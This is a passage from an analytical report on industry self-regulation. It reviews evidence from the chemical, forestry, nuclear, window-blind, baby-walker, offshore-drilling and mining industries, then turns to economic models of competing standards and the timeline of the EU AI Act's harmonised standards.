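They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. King and Lenox had described how this could happen, with membership making a poor performer look like other firms, so that it could relax its efforts once outsiders stopped pressing it.

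It is less certain that the programme increased pollution than that it failed to reduce it. The earlier version used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate ranged from a 2 per cent cut to a 12 per cent rise, and only some variants of the analysis showed a clear rise. The Dow argument also fails if a company that learns to clean up one plant applies the lesson to its others. But such learning would probably make the programme look better than it was, so it can't easily explain a finding that the programme did harm.

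### Fewer accidents among members

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found a safety benefit. It covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members again looked worse on the raw figures. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the work by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, gives 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 non-member plants. To correct for selection, the study used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already required it to control. A firm with a higher share could join more cheaply because it already had to do some of the programme's pollution work. The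 legal duty shouldn't affect accidents directly, because equipment that cleans the air leaving a plant does little to prevent falls or burst tanks.

With this correction the result reversed, and membership appeared to prevent 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69 per cent. The table gives the model's estimates for member plants.

| Accidents a year per 100 member plants | Without the programme | With the programme |
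|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process accidents and breaches related to the programme's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

These figures are hard to take literally. In the column without the programme, process accidents and code breaches outnumber all serious accidents, which is impossible because they are a subset of them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and the margins of error are wide because the sample contains only 304 accidents. The reduction in all accidents is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant at any of them. The model also implies that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members actually had.

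A more cautious method, which matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59, so this would mean that joining cut their accidents by just under 30 per cent. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how seriously managers took safety before they joined. Still, both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of about $180 million a year.

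### Why safety improved and pollution didn't

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the programme changed behaviour where good behaviour cost companies little and saved them money. Each chief executive had to sign an annual report on the company's safety and environmental record, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading firms pressed lagging firms to improve. Plants also had to audit their own safety. These practices draw senior managers' attention to safety, and workers have a strong reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance and legal costs.

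Attention alone does less to reduce pollution, because a plant may have to redesign its process or buy equipment to treat its waste. The law also left many of the chemicals in the emissions register unrestricted, so a company that spent the money might get nothing back. The forestry programmes showed a similar pattern, as the industry-backed one added requirements that cost its members little.

The two problems also threaten the industry's reputation differently. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a slow improvement in emissions at one plant is much harder for the public to notice. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by working on public perception instead of pollution. A programme meant to prevent another Bhopal could therefore serve its members well without reducing everyday pollution.

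A single verdict on whether "self-regulation works" would hide this. Both studies covered nearly the same members, trade association and years, with a similar lack of sanctions.

### What outside certification changed

By the late 1990s many people blamed the programme's failures on the lack of independent checks. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. But when campaigners tested the programme in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give them information that the programme required members to share (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor and renew it every three years.

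The change applied only to members, so researchers could measure how members' records shifted after 2005 and subtract the shift among non-members over the same period, which removes any trend that both groups shared. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) did this for 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010, and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions. Both studies also checked whether selection into the programme could explain the result.

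The accident study might have missed a modest benefit because accidents were rare. The 2014 version, which covered slightly more facilities, included only 150 accidents in sixteen years, about 55 of them at member plants. Members had none in two of those years. Emissions are easier to study because every plant reports them every year, so finding no effect on emissions is stronger evidence.

The most likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management practices. A company can have a well-documented system for setting its own pollution targets and still set easy ones. Independent inspection makes firms follow the rules, but this may change nothing if the rules require little. However, Li and colleagues cite two studies in which facilities certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, did improve their environmental performance. That standard also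 covers management systems and sets no limit on emissions, so the type of audit can't be the whole explanation. Firms that seek such a certificate may be more willing to improve than firms whose trade association orders them to get one.

The benefit for safety may also have faded. When Li and colleagues applied a model much like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to data from 1995 to 2010, membership no longer reduced accidents significantly. This could be erosion, but they also suggest that the rest of the industry had caught up. By 2002 even the trade association recognised that American regulation had caught up with its requirements. If the law now makes everyone do much of what members once did voluntarily, the gap between members and non-members will narrow even if no member becomes less safe.

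### Early and late joiners of a climate programme

Firms that join at different times may also have different reasons for joining. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) examines Climate Challenge, an agreement between American electricity companies and the US Department of Energy that ran from 1995 to 2000. The industry wanted to prevent laws on greenhouse gases, and the department said openly that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Each company set its own target, faced no penalty for missing it, and could leave at any time.

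Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared 132 utilities, which together produced 61 per cent of the country's electricity. Early joiners signed up at or before an official ceremony in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiations over the rules. They cut their emissions significantly more than companies that never joined. Companies that signed up later did no better than those that never joined. The programme made no significant difference when both groups of joiners were combined.

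The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, depended more on regulators, were better known and had closer ties to the trade association. This supports the claim that outside pressure produces real effort. Late joiners could gain respectability without doing much, because critics often looked only at whether a company had signed. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

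But selection complicates this result too, in the opposite direction from Responsible Care. Early joiners had already invested more in environmental improvements than late joiners, and the Department of Energy had suggested that companies might earn credit for their cuts under any future law. A company already cutting its emissions therefore had good reason to join and record those cuts. Some of the early joiners' progress would probably have happened without the programme.

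A few committed founders can make a voluntary standard look effective in its first years. Members' average performance then declines as less committed firms join, even if the founders keep up their efforts and the rules stay the same. To distinguish this change in membership from erosion, researchers have to follow the same firms over time.

### Excluding lenient auditors

In forestry, inspected firms can influence enforcement even where they don't control the standard. Timber companies hold less than a third of the votes in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), but the FSC lets each forest manager choose among competing auditing companies. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, measured how much these auditors differ, using more than 6,000 yearly records of forests in the Americas and Asia from 2015 to 2019.

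A simple count of reported violations would run into the selection problem again, because a careless manager may deliberately pick a lenient auditor. Isman therefore adjusted for the characteristics of each forest and audit, and for hidden differences that might affect both the choice of auditor and the number of violations. After these adjustments, the most lenient auditor reported about a third as many violations as the strictest. Forest managers seemed to value leniency, as they were willing to pay over $4,000 more, about 40 per cent of the average fee, for an auditor lenient enough to report one standard deviation fewer violations.

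The FSC can have its accreditation body, which licenses the auditors, suspend a lenient one. Isman simulated suspending the most lenient auditor. Some forests would move to a stricter auditor and have to correct more violations, but others would give up certification, and participation would fall by almost 6 per cent. Quality would rise by 2.5 per cent across all the forests, including those that left. Isman measured quality by the expected number of violations that auditors report, not directly by the state of the trees, since a forest must correct reported violations to stay certified.

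When Isman raised the minimum strictness of all auditors in the simulation, the total stayed above its starting level for increases of up to about 250 per cent. Beyond that, the losses from forests leaving outweighed the gains from stricter audits. A less drastic remedy may be to watch the auditors more closely, because an inspection by the accreditation body was associated with a doubling of the violations an auditor reported.

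The suspension is simulated, but forest companies do leave when certification becomes more demanding. In 2014 the FSC moved to require certified forests to keep at least 80 per cent of their large undisturbed areas intact. Isman and co-authors found that Russian logging concessions containing such areas then became less likely to obtain or keep a certificate than concessions without them.

### The nuclear operators' institute

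Defenders of industry control most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, to set standards for their own plants and inspect them. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. If he was right, an industry-run body can hold its members to strict standards.

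The book's title refers to nuclear operators' shared fate, the condition that admirers usually mention first. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also backs INPO. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice passed a critical assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Admirers also credit insurers, who can charge a badly run plant more, and rankings that let chief executives compare their plants with their peers'.

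King and Lenox add that the industry had few companies and that regulation reduced competition among them. An operator that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival, and so had less temptation to free-ride.

All these conditions were present at once, so we can't tell from INPO's record which of them mattered. Perhaps the regulator would have been enough without the rankings, or each condition worked only in combination with the others. There are also no non-members to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join such programmes at about the same time, which makes the programmes' effects hard to identify. If American reactors became safer in the 1980s, INPO may have been responsible, but so may the regulator's own rules, better equipment or alarm over Three Mile Island.

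Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, offers a rough comparison with INPO. As in the nuclear industry, chemical firms shared a reputation and their chief executives met to press the laggards, but pollution did not fall faster among members than among non-members. This suggests that a shared fate and peer pressure aren't always enough, and it fits King and Lenox's view that INPO succeeded because a regulator could enforce INPO's judgements. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes effective programmes as relying on clear and impartial evaluation, and on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. But compared with the nuclear industry, the chemical industry also had many more firms, stronger competition and a wider range of products, any of which could explain why its programme achieved less.

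## Regulators' records and official inquiries: window cords and offshore drilling

Comparing firms can show what a programme achieved, but it seldom shows why the programme's rules changed when they did. Government files can help because regulators keep dated letters, votes and accident reports. One of the fullest American files concerns window-blind cords, which have strangled more than 200 young children since 1996.

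### Why the regulator has to wait for the industry

Between 1968 and 1970, a national commission held 22 days of hearings on dangerous household products. Trade associations and testing bodies praised self-regulation, but many commissioners doubted that it could prevent injuries, according to *Governing Safety*, a history of the hearings. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972. In 1981, Congress partly returned to self-regulation by requiring the CPSC to rely on adequate voluntary standards. The CPSC says such standards usually take less time than federal rules and save the government money.

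Even when a voluntary standard falls short, the CPSC must meet further requirements before replacing it with a rule of its own. The rule's benefits must bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and the rule must be the least burdensome way to reduce the risk (Judge Pan, *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2023).

Suppose a product kills ten children a year, and the CPSC would accept a standard that prevents eight of those deaths. Manufacturers who adopt that standard avoid a federal rule, and the law gives them no reason to prevent a ninth death. The statute thus creates the incentive that the pre-emption model describes. A weaker standard can also protect the industry, because if it prevents six deaths, preventing the other four has to justify the whole cost of a federal rule.

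### The window-cord standard since 1996

The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) writes the American standard for window cords and publishes it through ANSI. A child can strangle in a loop of cord or with a long cord wrapped around their neck, and may die within two or three minutes. Since 2018 the standard has treated "stock" blinds, which are largely finished before sale, differently from "custom" blinds, which firms make to order. The table relies mainly on Pan's judgment and on the history in CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022), its proposal for a federal rule.

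| Edition | Pressure beforehand | What changed | What stayed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | CPSC staff began work with the manufacturers on strangulations in 1995 | Separate pull cords or a breakaway tassel; a device to hold loops taut; warnings | Long hanging cords; loose inner cords |
| 2002 | Staff letters in 2001 and 2002 | Stops on inner cords | Long hanging cords |
| 2007 | A joint review of 79 deaths | Blinds must work less well if the buyer has not installed the tension device | Blinds that still partly work with a loose loop |
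| 2009–10 | A staff letter about the first attempt; an industry-wide recall in December 2009 | Provisional rules for the inner cords of Roman shades | Long hanging cords; loops |
| 2012 | A public meeting in 2010; a staff letter in February 2012 | Durability tests; warnings on packaging | Long hanging cords; loops |
| 2018 | A petition, granted in 2014; first formal step towards a federal rule in 2015 | Stock blinds: no cords, inaccessible cords or cords of 8 inches at most. Custom blinds: shorter cords by default | Long cords and loops on custom blinds |
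| 2022, in force June 2024 | A staff draft of a federal rule in autumn 2021; formal proposal in January 2022 | Custom blinds: no free-hanging cords; stricter tension devices | Loops with tension devices; retractable cords |

The sequence of revisions supports the claim that pressure tightens standards. CPSC staff had asked for changes before most of the revisions, and the biggest revision followed a petition from consumer groups and the first step towards a law. No edition in the table reversed an earlier improvement, which counts against the idea that a business-controlled standard must weaken over time.

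But the manufacturers usually granted only part of what the staff wanted. In 2001 the staff asked them to add stops to inner cords and eliminate hanging cords long enough to go around a baby's neck. The manufacturers introduced the stops in 2002, but long hanging cords remained on stock blinds until 2018 and on custom blinds until 2024.

Many of the early requirements also depended on parents. A loop was safe only if the buyer fixed its tension device to the wall, and many buyers never did. According to CPSC's *Corded Window Coverings; Request for Comments and Information* (2015), engineers checked 249 incidents against the 2014 edition, which differed little from that of 2012. They concluded that it addressed the hazard in 26 per cent of cases and did not in 57 per cent, and that they had too little information to judge the rest. Even the consumer groups had given a lower figure. According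 to the CPSC's summary of their petition, the 2012 edition would not have prevented about 40 per cent of injuries and deaths.

Linda Kaiser, whose one-year-old daughter was killed by a blind cord in 2002, told Safety Research & Strategies (2015) that the technology now existed but the industry was "still dragging their feet". The commissioners had voted unanimously to grant the petition, though Commissioner Ann Marie Buerkle had significant reservations about whether they could justify a mandatory standard.

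The best evidence that the industry tightened its standard only as far as it had to comes from the years after 2018. In December 2018, a group that included CPSC staff finished drafting a test for rigid cord shrouds, hard tubes that keep a cord out of a child's reach. WCMA said in August 2019, and again in November, that it would put the test to a vote. It still hadn't by September 2021, when the staff wrote to ask for it again. WCMA had also paused a wider revision because Canada had published a regulation with different tests. That may have justified the pause, but it doesn't explain the delay to the shroud test, which WCMA had promised to go ahead with anyway. Once the CPSC proposed a rule, WCMA presented and approved a new edition within about eight months.

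These dates can't show what the manufacturers would have done without pressure. Cordless blinds may already have made up a quarter of sales by 2015, so the industry might have abandoned cords eventually. Cost was probably not a decisive obstacle, at least for stock blinds. CPSC's final *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) reports that sales of stock blinds rose after the 2018 change, although some prices doubled.

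### Whether fewer children died

WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* says that incidents have declined steadily under the association's standard. The CPSC's final rule lists 37 reported deaths from 2014 to 2017 and 22 from 2018 to 2021, which is consistent with a decline.

But reports of deaths can arrive late. In January 2022 the CPSC knew of three deaths that had occurred in 2020, and by November it knew of eight. The agency warns against drawing conclusions from yearly changes in these counts. Blinds also last roughly seven to fifteen years, so many of those in use in 2021 predated the 2018 edition. In 123 of the 209 deaths and near-misses between 2009 and 2021, investigators couldn't tell whether the blind was stock or custom.

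The CPSC's national estimate of about eight deaths a year between 2009 and 2020 doesn't settle the question either. It is based on the assumption that window cords always cause 35 per cent of strangulation deaths among children under five, a share taken from a 2002 study. If safer blinds had reduced that share, the estimate would not reflect the change. The standard has probably saved lives, since it removed several known strangulation hazards, but these figures can't show how many.

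### The federal rule and the appeals court

When WCMA put the 2022 edition of its standard to a vote, CPSC staff, two consumer groups and a safety consultancy voted against it but could not block it. The new edition still let a retractable cord extend by up to 36 inches and left buyers to install tension devices on loops.

That November the commissioners voted 4–0 to require custom blinds to meet the rules for stock blinds, with some additional ways to comply. WCMA (2022) had argued that its standard already dealt with the largest source of danger because stock blinds were about 80 per cent of the market, but by the CPSC's figures, custom blinds made up 44 per cent of units sold. WCMA sued, and the court suspended the rule before it took effect.

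The court struck the rule down in September 2023. Pan's opinion for all three judges found that the CPSC had wrongly withheld the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits. It also found that the agency had calculated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of stock blinds, which are generally cheaper, and had given firms only 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters had called this deadline impossible, and the CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years, depending on the product. The commissioners relied instead on a single manufacturer that thought 180 days was enough.

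None of these faults concerned the danger of the cords. The judges upheld the finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate, and accepted that the CPSC could aim to eliminate the risk rather than reduce it. They also rejected WCMA's complaint that the proposal had ignored the unfinished 2022 edition of the standard. Had they accepted it, a trade association could have delayed any rule by starting a new draft whenever the regulator was ready to act.

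The case therefore made "just enough" a more demanding target in principle, but it also showed how hard that target is for the CPSC to enforce. Nearly nine years passed between the vote to grant the petition and the ruling that left custom blinds without a federal rule. Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) noted that the CPSC could write a replacement. CPSC's *Voluntary Standard(s)* lists letters from December 2023 and April 2025, so the discussion continued. Since June 2024, however, the 2022 edition of the industry's own standard has set the requirements for custom blinds.

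Protection is firmer for stock blinds because a separate rule, CPSC (2022), declared hazardous cords on them a substantial product hazard from December 2022. Even if the industry rewrote its standard, stock blinds with those cords would remain illegal to sell.

The distinction between stock and custom blinds matters more as people buy custom blinds online. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) complained that custom designs were identical to the corded stock blinds manufacturers had given up in 2018, and that online sales were making custom blinds more affordable. The 2022 edition has since addressed part of this complaint by removing free-hanging cords, but not the part about loops.

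The CPSC is now using the same mixture of cooperation and threat on ladders for above-ground pools. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*, Feldman (2026) said that staff had identified 128 drownings of children under five between 2020 and 2025 in which a child reportedly or probably used a ladder to get in. Existing standards don't include a measurable definition of a child-resistant ladder. Staff will work on a measurable definition with industry, doctors and consumer advocates, and Feldman said that mandatory requirements "remain on the table" if progress is too slow. Ladder makers who have followed the window-cord case may not take that threat very seriously.

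### Baby walkers

A voluntary standard seems to have worked much better for baby walkers, the wheeled seats in which infants push themselves around. The worst danger is a fall down the stairs. The CPSC took a first step towards a federal rule in 1994. In 1997 the industry's voluntary standard began to require that a walker either be too wide for an ordinary doorway or stop at the edge of a step. The CPSC ended its rulemaking in 2002, as the law on voluntary standards intends.

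*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims and colleagues, *Pediatrics*, 2018) used a national sample of emergency department records to track injuries to children under 15 months. Between 1990 and 2003, yearly injuries fell by 84.5 per cent, from about 20,650 to about 3,200, and falls down stairs dropped by 91 per cent, all before there was a federal standard for walkers.

In 2008 Congress ordered the CPSC to replace voluntary standards for cribs, walkers and similar infant products with mandatory ones. The 2010 walker rule built on the voluntary standard but made the stair test stricter and added a test for parking brakes. Sims and colleagues found that average yearly injuries were 22.7 per cent lower in the four years after the rule than in the four years before. Because injuries had already fallen so far, this drop was much smaller in absolute numbers than the earlier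 one.

The voluntary standard can't account for all of the earlier fall in injuries, because Sims and colleagues measured that fall from seven years before the stair requirement. Parents were also switching to stationary play centres. But if declining use had been the only cause, injuries of every kind should have fallen at about the same rate. Stair falls declined faster than total injuries, which suggests that the new design helped. The 2010 comparison has similar problems, since fewer families were using walkers and old ones were disappearing from homes.

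The stair requirement for walkers had an advantage over the early cord standards because it built the protection into the product, so parents didn't have to screw anything to a wall or remember to use it. Both industries wrote voluntary standards in response to a threatened federal rule, so pressure alone doesn't explain why the walker standard did so much better. Walker makers could remove most of the danger and still sell a walker, while blind makers had to replace the mechanism that operated many of their products.

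The federal rule also applies to companies that might ignore a voluntary one. The CPSC (2026) told consumers to stop using Pvauert infant walkers, which violated the mandatory standard and posed a risk of serious injury or death from falls. Before 2010, failing the industry's stair test did not in itself violate federal law.

### The American Petroleum Institute and Deepwater Horizon

In offshore drilling, unlike household products, the government based its own regulations on the industry's standards. The American Petroleum Institute (API) writes many of those standards and is also the oil industry's main lobby group in Washington. On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate.

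The commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), concluded that API's lobbying compromised its ability to set safety standards. API regularly resisted government rules that would make drilling safer but more expensive. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards had suffered as a result, and one said they increasingly reflected what almost every operator could already do rather than the best practice. Because the Interior Department had relied on API in writing its own rules, the commission thought these weaknesses had also undermined federal regulation.

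An earlier episode in offshore drilling resembles the history of window cords. In 1991 the Interior Department considered requiring offshore companies to have a safety management programme. The American Petroleum Institute published a voluntary recommended practice in 1993 instead, and the department did not make it mandatory until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

The evidence about weak standards is suggestive but limited. Industry officials had little reason to criticize their own standards, which makes their testimony more credible. But the commission didn't compare successive editions, as the forestry researchers did, so its findings don't show whether API's standards had weakened or had always been modest. The commission also blamed the blowout mainly on management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, the companies working on the well.

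It did find one gap that bore directly on the accident. Before leaving a well, a crew may lower the pressure inside it to see whether oil or gas leaks in, which would mean the cement has failed. The Deepwater Horizon crew misread the result of this test. Neither federal regulations nor written industry protocols set out how to run or interpret it.

The commission also reported that between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so it is hard to blame the difference on the companies alone. European governments required operators to demonstrate that their installations were safe, but working conditions and the mix of activities also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of API's standards.

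### What the industry built

The commission wanted the industry to set up a safety institute that would write demanding standards, inspect its members and enforce the standards. The main model was INPO, the nuclear operators' body. The commission insisted that the institute be separate from API, because an organisation that lobbies against regulation would struggle to be a credible judge of safety. It also wanted a stronger government regulator to back the institute. It conceded that oil companies might be more reluctant than nuclear operators to share technical information.

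In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside API, where it remained in 2025. The centre promotes safety management, collects incident data from its members and helps organise outside audits. It does some of what the commission proposed, but without the independence the commission considered essential.

API argues that its standards work is separate from its lobbying, and that the people who design and run drilling equipment know best how to make it safe. ANSI accredits the process, which is open to regulators, academics and other outsiders. Governments in many countries use the standards, which suggests they have value. This is a good argument for involving industry engineers in writing standards, but a weaker one for housing the work in a lobby group, since engineers could give the same advice to an independent institute.

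Inquiries also give a lopsided picture of such bodies, because governments hold them after disasters, not after a crew keeps a well under control by following an API standard. *Damned for Their Judgment* (Heidt, 2010) shows the same bias in lawsuits, using the case of a trade association that suggested minimum depths for swimming pools. A deeper pool makes diving safer but increases the risk of drowning. A jury held the association liable for $6.6 million after a diving injury, and it filed for bankruptcy. Heidt points out that jurors see the injured plaintiff but never the people the chosen design protected.

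After the blowout, API replaced its recommended practice on blowout preventers, the large valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, with a standard in firmer language. The Interior Department made that standard part of a stricter federal rule in 2016. It relaxed some of the rule's other requirements in 2019, with API's support, and tightened several again in 2023. A government department, rather than a body that the oil companies controlled, therefore loosened the requirements in 2019.

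## How multiplying standards can delay compliance

Window cord makers and offshore drillers each had one main industry standard to follow, but other industries have several. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes organisations that face so many overlapping AI standards that they struggle to decide which to adopt.

Extra standards could delay compliance directly in two ways. Repeated audits may take time away from safety work, and firms or lawmakers may wait for a single standard or a finished one. Extra standards may also let firms choose the easiest one and leave buyers unable to tell a strict label from a weak one. These effects mainly lower the level of protection, though a firm that has joined a weak scheme may also put off joining a strict one.

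### Choosing the easiest standard

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, explains when firms choose lenient standards. In the model, a firm needs an outside body's approval to convince buyers and can choose among bodies that differ in strictness. Buyers know how strict each body is but see only whether the product passed. The firm therefore picks the most lenient body whose approval will still persuade them.

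Suppose, with invented figures, that a product's hidden safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and that buyers want the product only if they expect a score of at least 2. Without approval, they expect 0 and don't buy. If an approval body passes everything above −6, the average approved product scores exactly 2, so buyers will just accept it. That body passes 80 per cent of products, but buyers would refuse half of those if they knew the true scores. A body with a pass mark of 2 would protect buyers much better, but the firm avoids it because it would pass only 40 per cent.

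If buyers are more suspicious and want an expected score of 6, the lenient body's approval won't persuade them. The firm must either go to the body with the pass mark of 2 or win buyers over with a concession, such as a lower price. In this model, a choice of standards therefore does the most damage when buyers are easily satisfied. That is a concern for safety standards, because the buyer of a dangerous product is often not the person it hurts.

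In 2009, companies that make DNA to order could choose between a stricter and an easier safety standard, and they rejected the easier one. These companies check orders and customers so that they don't supply someone who intends harm. Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar, recounts in *Self-Governance in Science* (2017) that a mostly German trade association had drafted a fairly demanding code when two large companies proposed a cheaper way of checking. People outside the industry criticized the cheaper proposal, and customers and the press were paying attention. In November 2009 the association adopted its stricter code. The two companies joined three others in a rival consortium, which published its own code the same month and also left out the cheaper option.

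The US government's final guidance appeared almost a year later, so competition between two private codes had not slowed the industry down. Maurer had written a paper with executives from the association's member firms, and he may give the industry more credit than others would. The texts of the codes also can't show how carefully companies checked their orders. Still, the outcome is what Lerner and Tirole's model implies for a suspicious audience, and it suggests that outside pressure can matter more than the number of standards.

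### Labels that buyers cannot tell apart

A second label can reduce total protection even if buyers understand both labels perfectly. Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon showed this in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), which models a campaign group's label alongside one created by industry. The industry's label attracts some firms that would otherwise have joined no scheme, but it also lets members of the stricter scheme switch to a cheaper one.

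In an invented example with 100 firms, the strict label requires 10 units of protection and the industry label requires 4.

| | Firms with the strict label | Firms with the industry label | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict label alone | 40 | None | 400 |
| Industry label attracts mostly newcomers | 30 | 40 (10 switchers, 30 newcomers) | 460 |
| Industry label attracts mostly switchers | 15 | 45 (25 switchers, 20 newcomers) | 330 |

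Each firm that switches lowers the total by 6 units and each newcomer adds 4, so the industry label raises the total only if it attracts more than 1.5 newcomers for every switcher. A weak label is therefore most likely to help where few firms meet the strict one, and most likely to do harm where many firms already meet it but would prefer to do less. The example keeps both standards fixed, although a scheme may tighten or relax its rules once it has a competitor.

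Buyers who can't tell the labels apart make matters worse. Suppose the strict label costs a firm 6 per product and buyers would pay an extra 8 for it, while the weak label costs 2 and buyers would pay an extra 2. If buyers can tell the labels apart, the firm makes a profit of 2 on the strict label and nothing on the weak one. If they can't, and half the labelled products carry each label, they will pay an extra 5 for either. The firm then loses 1 on the strict label and makes 3 on the weak one. Firms leave the strict scheme, the average labelled product gets worse, and buyers learn to pay less for any label.

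Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon reached a similar conclusion in *Label Confusion* (2011). In their model, even slight uncertainty about what labels require makes them less informative, and the problem grows with the number of labels. Good comparisons between labels can prevent this. The two competing American forestry programmes, for example, both tightened their rules while campaigners and large retailers were studying the differences between them.

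### Repeated audits and the mining merger

A firm that supplies several customers may have to pass a separate audit for each. Suppose a mine's safety manager works 46 weeks a year, each audit takes 4 weeks to prepare and attend, and the mine needs repairs that will take 40 weeks to organise. With one audit, the manager has 42 weeks left and finishes within the year. With six, only 22 weeks remain, and the same repairs take almost two years. The mine complies later even though it hasn't chosen a weaker standard or ignored any requirement. The Bangladesh Accord avoided this problem by giving each factory a single list of repairs.

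Mining companies have complained of this burden for years. The Copper Mark, the International Council on Mining and Metals, the Mining Association of Canada and the World Gold Council are trying to merge their standards, partly to reduce the burden. The four organisations estimate that nearly 100 companies would apply the combined standard at about 600 sites in some 60 countries.

Three of the four partners are associations of mining companies, and the copper industry founded the fourth, the Copper Mark, though outsiders now help govern it. The partners have therefore kept control of the drafting, with advice from two groups, one of companies and one of outside stakeholders. They propose to hand the finished standard to a new organisation with an independent chair and a multistakeholder board.

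Critics compare this plan with the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA), which is staying out of the merger. IRMA divides its board seats equally among mining companies, purchasers, investors, unions, affected communities and campaign groups. Mining companies therefore hold only a sixth of the seats, though they, like any other group, can block a decision if both their members vote against it. Campaigners fear that the merged standard will crowd out IRMA's stricter one. They also object to the merged standard's levels of achievement, which ran from "foundational" to "leading" practice in the first draft, because customers might accept a mine that stays at the lowest level.

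The partners consulted the public on that draft in late 2024 and on a revised one in late 2025, when the four schemes were still operating separately. A mining company that had joined none of them had a reason to wait for the merged version. Merging standards can therefore also cause some delay before it saves companies any audits, though it is hard to know how many have waited.

### Waiting for a winner

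Waiting to comply can make sense for a firm even when it is bad for safety. Suppose complying with either of two standards costs 10, and customers are equally likely to settle on either one. A firm that complies now and guesses wrong must pay another 10, so its expected cost is 15. If it waits a year until customers have settled on one, it pays 10 and loses 2 in business, for a total of 12. With only one standard, the firm would comply at once, because waiting would add 2 and save nothing.

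A firm has less reason to wait if the standards overlap. If work on one standard counts for 70 per cent of the work on the other, a wrong guess costs only 3 more. The expected cost of acting now then falls to 11.5, so the firm should start. It should also start if customers are impatient enough that a year's delay would cost 6 instead of 2. Rival standards are therefore most likely to cause delay when they conflict and nobody is pressing firms to act.

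An unfinished standard can delay compliance in much the same way, because a firm that starts early may have to redo the work when the final text appears.

### The late standards for the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, assessing credit or controlling a lift. Many of these duties are broad. For example, a company must reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't define "acceptable". The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the detail in harmonised standards, which their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers.

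| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for the standards |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 30 April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards, later moved to 31 August 2025 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
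| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces that it has cited the first harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

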